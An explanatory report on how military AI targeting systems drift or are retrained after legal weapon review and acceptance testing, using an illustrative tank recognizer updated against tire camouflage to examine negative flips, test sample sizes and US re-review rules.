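# Military AI systems changed after approval, and whether the weapon review still describes them

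## What a weapon review and an acceptance test approve

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. Other systems, including autonomous weapons, select and attack a target without a further human decision. Before either kind of system enters service, a state may put it through two checks. In a weapon review, lawyers work out whether the armed forces can use it lawfully. Acceptance is the buyer's formal decision, after testing, that the delivered system meets the contract.

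Both checks cover the system as it stood on a particular date. Military AI often changes after that. Developers retrain it on new data, operators change its settings, and updates let it do more by itself. An approval from two years ago can therefore describe a version that is no longer in use, even if the system's name is the same.

### Article 36

The main legal source for weapon reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. For any new weapon, means or method of warfare, each state party must determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by other international law binding on it. A "means" of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A "method" is the way forces use their weapons and equipment.

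The words "some or all" matter in practice because they let a reviewer approve a weapon with limits on its use. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries. It reports that in the Netherlands very few weapons or types of ammunition had passed without conditions.

The Article 36 review duty applies at four stages: study, development, acquisition and adoption. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains what each involves. A study can be as little as a research contract with a university, and a light review is enough. Development usually calls for a closer look. A state that buys a finished weapon has to review it for itself and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or of another government. Adoption means entry into service, and its review can be short if the earlier ones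 went well. All four stages come before regular use or just as it begins. Article 36 names no stage for the years of service that follow, when the owner of an AI system may go on changing it.

The article also doesn't prescribe a procedure. Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), infer that each party needs at least a formal, standing mechanism. Buchan reads the duty more loosely and thinks a temporary committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser could carry out the review. But Buchan doubts that people on the battlefield would have the technical knowledge to review AI, or could reach experts who have it.

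The ICRC (2024) counted 174 parties to the protocol in June 2024, but far fewer seem to carry out the duty to review new weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct such reviews, though the true number could be higher because states tend to keep their reviews secret.

The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, yet both review weapons. The United States set up its review mechanism in 1974, three years before the protocol. It treats the reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Buchan thinks that every state has a narrower duty, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. In Buchan's view, a state cannot do that without checking a weapon before fielding it. If the American position is right, the United States could rewrite or drop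 its reviews by changing its policy.

### The reviewer's questions

According to Lawand and colleagues, the reviewer first checks whether the weapon falls under a specific ban, such as those on poison, chemical and biological weapons, and lasers designed to blind. If none applies, the reviewer applies the general rules. These prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that is, harm to combatants beyond what the weapon's military purpose can justify, and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature because nobody can direct them at a specific military target or limit their effects. The reviewer also considers severe and lasting damage to the environment. Where no existing rule covers a weapon, Lawand and colleagues would test it against the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Buchan does not accept this test as a separate legal standard.

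Software seldom raises the older questions by itself. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano point out, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), that neither treaties nor customary law prohibit AI systems as such. And a new image-recognition model does not alter the wound that a missile makes. It can alter where the missile goes, which is why a system that helps to select targets brings in three further rules:

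- Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, including checks on the target.

Commanders normally apply these rules on the spot, because the outcome depends on the circumstances. Buchan compares two soldiers who fire into dense woodland after hearing something move. One has no other information, so the attack is probably indiscriminate. The other is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that wood, so the same shots are probably lawful. When software selects targets, its developers have made part of that judgment in advance, and the reviewer has to assess how well they made it.

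Scholars disagree about how far the review should extend. Vestner and Borgesano would include the three rules when a system makes targeting-law assessments autonomously, which could exclude a program that only makes recommendations. Buchan counts such a program as a means of warfare if it contributes to the targeting process, even when people make the final decision, and would have reviewers attach conditions whenever a system makes the rules harder to follow. American reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, so whether they cover such a program depends largely on whether it is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan's wider reading seems better, because wrongly recommending a building as a target can lead to the same strike whether a person or a program gives the final command.

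### Test evidence and assumed use

A lawyer cannot answer these questions from the design alone. Lawand and colleagues want reviewers to examine how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is, what area the weapon covers, and whether its users can confine its effects to the target. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Germany's reviewers normally receive a complete technical description that includes the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks. The Belgian commission always requests the manufacturer's description and may run its own tests.

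All this evidence concerns what the ICRC's commentary on the protocol calls the weapon's "normal or expected use". The state does not have to foresee every misuse. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and pass those limits on to commanders. The approval then depends on the tests and on an assumption about where and how soldiers will drive the vehicle.

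Testers usually use a few error measures to summarize how well software recognizes targets. Recall is the share of real targets that the software flags. The false alarm rate is the share of other objects that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets.

Suppose testers show a tank-finding program 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles, and it flags 450 of the tanks and 25 of the others. Its recall is 90 percent, its false alarm rate is 5 percent, and its precision is about 95 percent.

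Developers often cannot explain why a neural network gives the answers it does, and Buchan warns that without an explanation, a strong test record "may be more luck than judgement". Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja also observe, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), that the company that built a system may hold extensive performance data, while contracts and proprietary claims hinder sharing it with the state that must review the system.

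### Acceptance

Acceptance is a matter of contract law. In the United States, federal buyers follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its *Subpart 46.1* (2026) defines acceptance as the act by which an authorized government representative takes ownership of supplies, or approves services, as partial or complete performance of a contract. Under *46.501 General*, acceptance acknowledges that the supplies or services meet the contract's quality and quantity requirements. It ordinarily follows the government's quality checks, and an official records it on a certificate.

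The legal review applies a different standard from the acceptance test. Article 36, as Buchan notes, does not require anyone to assess a weapon's efficiency or its costs and benefits. Suppose a contract for the tank finder requires 85 percent recall on daylight images and an answer within two seconds. The program meets both requirements, so the buyer signs. If the contract doesn't mention ambulances, the signature doesn't show whether the program mistakes them for armored vehicles, which a lawyer would want to know. A version that takes ten seconds to answer would fail the acceptance test but may still be lawful.

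American rules also allow conditional acceptance, in which the government accepts supplies that are incomplete or fall short of the contract, and the contractor must correct or complete them by a set date. In that case, further changes are already due when the government accepts the supplies.

### The reviewed baseline

Militaries changed weapons after approval long before AI. Goussac and Liivoja argue that AI systems are different because they need changes over time to stay safe and effective, so buying them can resemble buying a service more than buying goods. The ICRC took up the problem in Kyiv in April 2026, at a meeting of legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts. One of their questions was how reviews can stay effective when developers update systems continually and never deliver a fixed product, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized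 Development* (2026), an account from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School program.

To tell whether an approval still fits, one needs to know exactly what it covered. The reviewed baseline is the exact version, settings, data, intended use and test results on which the approval rested. Apart from the test results themselves, it has at least eight parts for a system like the tank finder, and each can change while the name stays the same:

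- Model weights, the learned numbers that turn an image into a score. Retraining replaces them, and the new file can go out under the old product name.
- Training data, meaning the images and the labels that people gave them. A contractor may add pictures from another region, or decide that a pickup truck with a mounted gun now counts as an armored vehicle.
- The decision threshold, which is the score above which the program reports a tank. An operator might lower it from 0.9 to 0.7 in a menu; the program then tends to find more tanks and to flag more tractors as well.
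- Data feeds. With a new camera, or heavier compression on the video link, the same model receives different pictures.
- The software version, which includes the code around the model. A patch to the part that merges repeated sightings can turn one tank into three on the operator's map.
- Autonomy functions, the tasks that the system performs without a human doing them. An update might allow a drone that could only navigate by itself to follow a target after it loses its radio link.
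- The human role. An analyst who once had ten minutes and a second source for each alert may now have thirty seconds, with no change to the code at all.
- The place and the type of target. A unit can take a program tested on tanks in open desert and use it on vans in a city.

A version number may well identify the weights and the code, but it is a poor guide to the threshold if operators can set that themselves, and it doesn't cover the analyst's thirty seconds.

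Lawand and colleagues recommend that reviewers keep an archive of their decisions, which they consider particularly useful for reviewing a modified version of an earlier weapon. For AI, the archive would need all eight items, because a later reviewer who has only the product name and the old conclusion cannot tell what has changed. Whether a change calls for a new review is a further legal question, and Buchan's answer is that the change must be "material".

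### Three sources of drift

The fielded system is the system as it runs in service on a given day. Drift is a growing difference between its behavior and the behavior the reviewers approved. It can come from people, the system's own learning or its surroundings.

People change a system when they retrain a model, move a threshold or connect a new sensor. In offline learning, developers train the model before release and then freeze its weights until somebody installs new ones. These changes should leave a record, such as a new file with a date and the name of whoever approved it. They also give testers an obvious time to run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check whether something that worked has stopped working. Buchan notes that attackers can also break into a system during development or deployment and reprogram it. They are unlikely to submit a change request.

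In-situ learning means that the system keeps learning while in use, without a separate release. Its weights change with what it encounters, so two initially identical drones may behave differently after a month over different terrain. According to Buchan, this limits even the most thorough testing before deployment, since the system can acquire and use new knowledge throughout its life. A reviewer can examine the learning process and the bounds its designers set on it, but nobody can test in advance exactly how a particular drone will behave after months of learning.

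The third source is a change in the system's environment, such as snowfall or the enemy repainting its vehicles, while the system itself stays the same. Buchan gives the example of an adversary who changes a school bus's appearance so that software mistakes it for a military transport.

Even a change in traffic can lower the program's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. Suppose the tank finder enters service on a front where half the vehicles are tanks, as in its tests. The enemy then withdraws most of its armor and civilian drivers return, so that only 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are tanks. With recall still at 90 percent and the false alarm rate still at 5 percent, the program flags 18 of the 20 tanks and 49 of the other 980 vehicles. Precision drops from about 95 percent to 27 percent. Yet the file is identical to the approved one, and the program would still meet a contract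 written in terms of recall and false alarm rate.

A rule that calls for a new review only when somebody modifies the weapon would miss this case. Lawand and colleagues propose that new evidence about a weapon's performance or effects should also trigger a new review, both during and after procurement. Belgium had a similar rule when Boulanin and Verbruggen described its procedure, under which the commission reconsiders its advice when new information appears. For such a rule to work for the tank finder, somebody at the front would have to count the wrong alerts and send the figures to the lawyers.

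## Tires on tanks: retraining a target recognizer in the field

In May 2025, lawyers and technical experts at a West Point symposium discussed a scenario in which the enemy puts tires on its tanks. An autonomous targeting system fails to recognize the tanks as military objectives, so its owner updates the software. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe the discussion in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They expect that armed forces will sometimes have to make such updates within hours, because the enemy can change its disguise just as fast. They ask at what point such an update requires a new legal review.

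The idea has a real precedent. Satellite images from August 2023 show a Russian bomber at Engels air base with car tires on its wings and fuselage. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed that the tires were there to confuse missiles that match targets against stored images, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Moore said that many computer vision models have trouble identifying a plane with tires on top (The Defense Post, 2024). Her explanation of the tires' purpose is not evidence of how many missiles they fooled.

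### From a missed tank to a new version

To update the recognizer, the developers first need images of tire-covered tanks, and the recognizer itself may be a poor source of them. If it saves only the objects it flags, it will not have saved images of the tanks it missed, and somebody has to search hours of footage for them.

Analysts then label the images by drawing a box around each vehicle and entering what it is. This can be hard, because farmers weigh down the plastic over their silage with old tires, and from above a silage heap can look rather like a tank covered in tires. The analysts also have to choose whether a tire-covered tank goes into the existing "tank" category or gets its own.

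To retrain the model, the developers run the labeled images through it, compare its outputs with the labels, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many thousands of times. They would normally mix in the old training images so that the model still recognizes ordinary tanks. But the model uses the same weights for every object, so an adjustment that raises the score of a tank under tires can also raise the score of a truck with spare wheels on its roof.

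The developers must test the new model on images they kept out of training. If frames from one video of a tank end up in both sets, the test mostly measures how well the model recognizes a tank it was trained on. Finally, the developers release the new weights to the vehicles or drones in the field. Any that are out of radio contact keep running the old version, so a commander may temporarily have two versions in service under one name.

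The US Navy has shown that a standing process can make retraining much faster. In 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose five companies to build a pipeline for tracking, modifying and redeploying the models that detect underwater targets, according to Verdict (2024). At an exercise in the fall of 2023, the time needed to update a model fell from six months to a few days, a 97 percent reduction, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. One of the companies, Domino Data Lab, later won a $16.5 million deal to develop, deploy and retrain models for the Navy's Project AMMO, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

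Taking 97 percent off six months leaves five or six days, so the update in the West Point scenario would have to be much faster still. The Navy's figure also measures only speed, and a model that is ready in five days may still make mistakes that the old one did not.

### What version 2 gains and loses

Suppose the developers test the old and the new recognizer on 20 tire-covered tanks and 500 civilian trucks. The numbers are illustrative.

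| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks found, of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Trucks wrongly flagged, of 500 | 5 | 20 |
| Recall | 40% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 4% |
| Precision | 62% (8 of 13 flags) | 47% (18 of 38 flags) |

Version 2 misses two tanks where version 1 missed twelve, so a crew fighting those tanks would prefer it. A civilian truck driver would prefer version 1, because more than half of the vehicles that version 2 flags are civilian trucks. For every two extra tanks it finds, version 2 flags three extra trucks.

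Overall accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between the two versions. Version 1 classifies 503 of the 520 vehicles correctly and version 2 classifies 498, so by that measure the update made the recognizer slightly worse. But accuracy gives equal weight to a missed tank and a truck flagged as a tank, while the crew would consider the first error worse and the truck's driver the second.

The update also changes the analysts' job, although nobody has rewritten their instructions. An analyst with an hour to check the flags has about four and a half minutes for each one with version 1, and about a minute and a half with version 2. The developers could raise version 2's decision threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system would then miss more tanks, and they would have another configuration to test.

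### Negative flips

The totals don't show which trucks version 2 gets wrong. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse.

Version 1 flagged only five trucks, so at least 15 of the 20 that version 2 flags must be negative flips. If version 2 flags none of the same five, all 20 are. The two tanks that version 2 misses are also negative flips if they are among the eight that version 1 found. The total is therefore between 15 and 22 of the 520 cases, or about 3 to 4 percent, and the developers have to compare the versions case by case to find the actual number.

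Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that go from right to wrong when one model replaces another. They compared two image-recognition networks that had the same design and training images and differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the test images. If half of these differences went each way, replacing one network with the other would turn about 5.2 percent of the images from right to wrong while the average stayed the same. Even replacing an old, weak network with a far better one produced a negative flip rate of 3 percent. A regression test that only checks whether overall accuracy has held steady or improved would miss these flips.

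In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured an update closer to the tank case, because the new model had more to learn. They trained the old network on 500 ImageNet categories, then trained a larger one on all 1,000. On the old categories, the error rate fell from 25.55 to 22.32 percent, but 6.14 percent of the images went from right to wrong. The lower error rate implies that about 9.4 percent went from wrong to right.

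Part of their explanation is that each added category leaves less room between neighboring ones, so a small shift in a boundary can leave an image on the other side. In one of their experiments, adding a category for dogs interfered with the existing one for cats. If the same thing happens with vehicles, adding a category for tire-covered tanks could disturb the recognizer's existing categories.

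Developers can reduce the problem. During training, Ricci and colleagues added a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores, so the network had to learn to score the old categories higher to classify them correctly. They also trained it to imitate the old network and a separately trained new one, with more emphasis on examples those networks had classified correctly. One variant cut the flips from 6.14 to 3.49 percent and also lowered the error rate. At that rate, the updated network would still make 349 new mistakes on 10,000 images.

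A team in a hurry would probably fine-tune a pretrained model on the old and new data together. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) calls this the straightforward approach and reports that it leads to a high negative flip rate.

It would help if the developers could predict the flips without checking every case. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to do this for language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. The five updates they studied, all within model families, raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points but still caused negative flips. No single warning sign worked best across all tasks and updates.

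On one set of multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu tested how well the new model's confidence separated flipped questions from unflipped ones. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model was less confident on a flipped question than on an unflipped one 82 to 85 percent of the time. Without that restriction, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

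They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of the cases back to the old model. This brought a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the fallback also discarded correct answers from the new model. The tests used language models, so the exact figures may not carry over to image recognizers. But soldiers would be in a harder position than the researchers, since nobody at the front knows beforehand which of the old model's answers were right.

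Running the old and new versions of the tank recognizer on the same labeled images makes it possible to examine every vehicle the two versions classify differently and see what the newly flagged trucks have in common. If most of them are carrying tires, the developers can add more images of such trucks to the training data, and a lawyer can take into account that their drivers are now in more danger.

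### How many clean trials are enough

Even a careful comparison can use too few images. Suppose a recognizer wrongly flags trucks at an unknown rate *p*, and testers show it *n* independent images of trucks. The chance that it makes no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it makes none, the testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any error rate that would have made that result less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

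So 100 trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 3 percent. Testers need 300 to support a rate below 1 percent. If the recognizer makes one mistake, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and supporting that same 1 percent claim takes roughly 475 trials.

Twenty tanks is a very small sample by this standard. Even if version 2 had found all of them, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 14 percent. It missed two, which gives a recall of 90 percent on this sample, but the upper bound on its miss rate is about 28 percent, so its true recall could be as low as about 72 percent.

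The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from a video of one tank are closer to one trial than to 300. To support the same claim separately for snow, dusk and heavy smoke, the testers need about 300 error-free trials in each condition.

The new version needs its own evidence, because it can fail on cases that the old version handled well (negative flips). Much of this evidence is quick to gather. Testers can run the old test images through version 2 in minutes, but the results are useful only if the developers have not been adjusting the model until it passes those images.

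Few pictures of tire-covered tanks exist, because hardly anyone had a reason to take them before the enemy adopted the disguise. At 20 usable images a day from the front, collecting 300 takes 15 days, and by then the enemy may have switched to hay bales. The developers could put tires on their own tanks and film those, or generate artificial images. But Buchan warns that systems trained on limited or synthetic data may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. A test on artificial images could miss the same problem. Developers who release an update within hours can therefore have good evidence of how it handles ordinary trucks but very little of how it handles the disguised tanks that prompted it.

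### When a changed weapon is "new"

Article 36 does not define "new". Lawand and colleagues read the word broadly in their 2006 guide. They count a weapon as new when a state first acquires it, even if other armies have used it for decades. They also say a state should review an existing weapon after joining a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality. Buchan agrees that a change in a state's legal obligations calls for another review.

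Lawand and colleagues describe modified weapons in two ways in the same sentence. The first wording covers a modification that alters the weapon's function. The second covers any weapon that has passed a review and is "subsequently modified", however small the change. Version 2 probably falls outside the first, since it looks for tanks just as version 1 did. It falls within the second, but so would a weapon that had only been repainted. Lawand and colleagues cite Australian, Belgian, Norwegian and American instructions as examples of state practice on modified weapons.

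Because Buchan's test of a material change depends on the facts of each case, Buchan rejects the view that states must review AI weapons continuously throughout their service life. Australia's official guide, however, provides for reviews of autonomous weapons during service. In Buchan's examples, software that passively defends a state's own networks needs a new review if a modification lets it pursue attackers into theirs, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. Version 2 falls somewhere between these examples. Its task is the same, but it classifies some vehicles differently, and a misclassification can get a truck driver killed.

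Cyber weapons are a closer comparison, because their makers also change them constantly. In their Lieber Institute article on war algorithms, Vestner and Borgesano note that operators usually tailor a cyber tool to a specific operation or target and may have to modify it often. The tool may then need repeated reviews, even during active hostilities. They suggest borrowing a standard from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under that standard, "significant changes" to a tool trigger a new review, while minor changes that do not alter its operational effects do not. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw in practice. They also consider Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools while planning an operation a useful model for AI.

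The comparison with cyber tools is more helpful on speed than on the boundary between significant and minor changes. A programmer who modifies a cyber tool usually intends a particular change and can point to the lines of code that make it. Retraining can alter millions of weights at once, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model will now flag more trucks. A lawyer can hardly classify the change as significant or minor until testers have compared the retrained model with the previous version.

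Pump Court Chambers, a group of English barristers writing for defense manufacturers, says an update can make a system legally new if it changes how the system selects or engages targets. They say the same can happen when an unchanged system is used in a different environment or against a different class of target. They treat the exact threshold as an open question.

Other legal scholars see no obstacle to treating behavior that a weapon has learned by itself in the field as a modification. The change matters legally, whoever or whatever caused it. But they distinguish this from optimization, in which the weapon finds a better way to reach the same goal. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target is still doing what the reviewers approved, which was to locate and shoot the target.

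These scholars, however, would exempt optimization from a new review only if it does not increase the risk of unlawful behavior. A weapon that learns to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed would need another review, even if it now destroys more targets.

Whether version 2 counts as an optimization depends on the condition. Its goal is still to find tanks, so it would count if only the goal mattered. But it flags four times as many civilian trucks, and if those flags can lead to attacks, the risk to civilians has grown.

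### A strict and a narrow reading

The US Army already has its own rule on modified weapons. McKee and Colclough want the Army to consider when a reviewed system needs another review after being retrained on new enemy tactics. The answer depends largely on how strictly one reads "new".

On a strict reading, any change in behavior that bears on a legal rule makes the weapon new. Version 2 clearly qualifies, because wrongly flagging trucks bears on distinction and the duty to verify targets. An advantage of this reading is that a lawyer sees the figures before the update goes out.

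Almost any retraining could require a new review. The twin networks that Yan and colleagues compared gave different answers on a tenth of the images, so even a developer who retrained a model on the same data might have to request one. If the enemy changes its disguise every week, reviews will soon back up. Meanwhile, the troops keep using version 1, which finds 8 out of 20 tanks. Missing a tank does not violate targeting law, but soldiers may die because of it, and a commander who cannot rely on the recognizer may decide to shell the whole tree line. The old approval offers little assurance either, because nobody had tested version 1 on tire-covered tanks when the reviewers approved it.

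Under a narrow reading, the update would need a new review only if it changed the weapon's function or effect. Version 2 is still used to find tanks, and any missile that relies on it carries the same warhead, so the update could go out the same afternoon without legal review.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what "effect" means. If it means only blast and fragments, retraining a recognizer can never change it, however many trucks the new version flags. If it also includes whom the weapon hits, version 2 has a different effect whenever a weapon attacks flagged vehicles without human review. In the illustrative sample, such a weapon would attack 20 trucks instead of 5. If analysts check the flags first, the number of trucks hit need not rise, provided they catch the extra errors while spending a third as long on each flag.

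Counting errors also doesn't show which vehicles the recognizer gets wrong. Suppose the developers produce a version 3 that finds 18 tanks and flags only five trucks, the same number as version 1. It looks like an improvement. But version 1 may have flagged army-style flatbeds close to the front, while version 3 flags farm trucks loaded with tires many miles behind it. Version 3 would then endanger people the original review did not consider.

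For a retrained recognizer, a reading between these two seems best. The retrained version should count as new if a comparison with the old one shows that it wrongly flags more civilian objects, or kinds of civilian object that the old one did not flag. Versions 2 and 3 would both need a review. A twin network whose flips are few and scattered among the same kinds of object would not need one, but the developers would have to run the comparison to know that.

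Such a review could be short, because it concerns only the targeting rules. Given the figures for version 2, a reviewer might well approve the program for analysts who confirm each tank with a second source, but reject it for a munition that attacks whatever the program flags.

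## When American and British rules require a changed weapon to be reviewed again

In the United States, the retrained tank finder would come under several rules, because the Pentagon assesses weapons through three processes and each has its own rule on later changes. In a legal review, lawyers decide whether the armed forces may use the weapon. In a senior policy review, top officials decide whether they want a particular weapon that selects its own targets. In the third process, testers find out how the weapon behaves. An update can therefore need new tests without needing a new legal opinion. Britain has a simpler system and, unlike the United States, is bound by Article 36.

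### The American legal review

The broadest American rule is in Directive 2311.01, the 2020 order governing the Defense Department's law of war program. The directive requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, as McKee and Colclough explain in their Lieber Institute article on the tire scenario. Directive 5000.01 requires an authorized attorney to carry out the review.

In their account, the word "modified" sets no minimum on how much a weapon must change. Retraining replaces the weights, so on a literal reading every retrained version of the tank finder needs a review.

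U.S. Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), has a narrower rule for changes in the field. As McKee and Colclough describe it, the earlier legal opinion lapses if soldiers alter a system in service in a way that substantially changes its purpose or "anticipated effects". The National Security Law Division, a central office that acts for the Army's top lawyer, must then review the system again.

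Version 2 has the same intended use as version 1, so whether it must be reviewed again depends on its effects. Its extra false alarms surely count as a substantial change if a munition attacks whatever the program flags, but the Army could argue that they don't if analysts check every flag first.

A unit can apply this rule only if it knows what the update changed. Soldiers who install version 2 without comparing it to version 1 have no reason to think the weapon's effects have changed, and will keep relying on the old opinion in good faith. The rule is also about modifications by soldiers, while a retrained model may come from a contractor. The contractor's update still modifies the weapon, so Directive 2311.01 should cover it, but it's less clear when the update invalidates the Army's earlier opinion.

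A second legal review might also change very little. The main questions in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual are whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or is specifically banned. Version 2 would get the same answers as version 1, since, for example, a false alarm rate of 4 percent doesn't make a tank finder inherently indiscriminate.

The rest of the review could help the truck drivers. According to McKee and Colclough, attorneys also assess restrictions on a weapon's use and the plan for employing it, and may recommend training or rules of engagement. But an attorney who hasn't seen the new false alarm figures would have little reason to recommend anything new.

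### New tests after a change

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software that identifies possible targets and points them out to an operator can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

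The directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers the tank finder if it is part of a missile launcher's controls, but probably not if it runs on an analyst's computer and the analyst phones in the coordinates, even though the same model makes the same mistakes in both cases.

For the weapons it covers, the directive requires "any further changes to the system" after initial operational testing to go through appropriate verification and testing, to make sure that they have not degraded critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief official for realistic weapons testing, directs this work. Testers must use the best methods available to the department, with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled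 and autonomous systems.

The directive has no separate rule for machine learning and doesn't mention it by name. Retraining doesn't need one, because replacing the weights is a change like any other. In-situ learning is harder to fit under the existing rules, because nobody can stop the weapon for a test after every adjustment it makes.

Some changes call for more testing than others. The directive refers to a system's "operating states", meaning its status at a given moment, and to a "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one state to another. A new or revised state gets additional tests. If the matrix changes, the director may require operational tests of the whole system again. For example, a drone might have states for navigating, searching, tracking and attacking. An update that lets it go from tracking to attacking without an operator's consent would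 change the matrix.

Retraining the drone's recognizer might not change the matrix. The drone could still go from searching to tracking when it recognizes a tank, but it would now sometimes mistake a truck loaded with tires for one. A tester who looked only for new states would miss this change. The general rule on changes still applies, but its stated purpose is to protect "critical safety features", a term the directive does not define. An abort button clearly qualifies, and the recognizer's ability to tell trucks from tanks should too, since the directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which include the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target.

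The policy requires tests of weapons with AI to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data. Policymakers therefore expected updates like the one for tires on tanks, and wanted to know before a war that such updates would be possible.

### Monitoring when nobody has changed the software

Directive 3000.09 also requires the service that owns a weapon to arrange monitoring to detect when a change in the system's design or operational environment calls for more tests. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify before fielding that someone is watching for changes in the environment, the data inputs and how people use the system.

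A monitoring team that counted false alarms could catch a problem that a rule on modified weapons misses, such as the tank finder's loss of precision after the enemy withdrew most of its tanks. The team could then ask for new tests. But the testing section does not require the team to send its figures to the lawyers, so the old legal opinion could stay in force even though the testers were worried.

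The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment.

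The GAO looked at ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and measured them against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is weaker than a directive. The survey therefore can't show how many fielded weapons go unmonitored. More worrying, the Pentagon division that helps teach people about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the others.

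### When senior officials must approve a variant

Certain autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

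Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts some autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, if they defend bases, ships or vehicles and attack only objects, such as incoming missiles. Another exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which would include some kinds of jamming.

If a weapon has already passed the senior review, a variant of it normally keeps the approval. It loses the approval if there is a substantial difference in one of the following:

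- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where its owner intends to use it
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures its owner expects from the enemy

The difference must also be large enough to put the variant outside what the officials approved. If it is, the variant needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding.

Putting tires on tanks is an enemy countermeasure, and version 2 arguably has a different algorithm, although the directive does not define "algorithm". But whether version 2 needs a new review probably depends on the scope of the first approval. If the officials approved "a recognizer for armored vehicles, retrained as the enemy changes its camouflage", the approval covers version 2. It does not if they approved one model with a stated false alarm rate of 1 percent. A broad approval can spare the developers many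 later reviews, but the official who writes it will know less about what they field.

The list doesn't name the decision threshold, the data feeds or the time a human has to check an alert, though all three are part of the reviewed baseline. Changing one of these might still change the mission or the algorithm, but nothing on the list would prompt an official to ask about it.

The case is clearer when a change takes the human out of the decision. If somebody modifies a non-autonomous weapon to act autonomously, it needs the senior review for the first time, unless an exemption applies. A particular formation of enemy tanks can count as an operator-selected target group, but a model of tank cannot. So if an update lets a missile attack any tank of a given model it comes across, the missile has become autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

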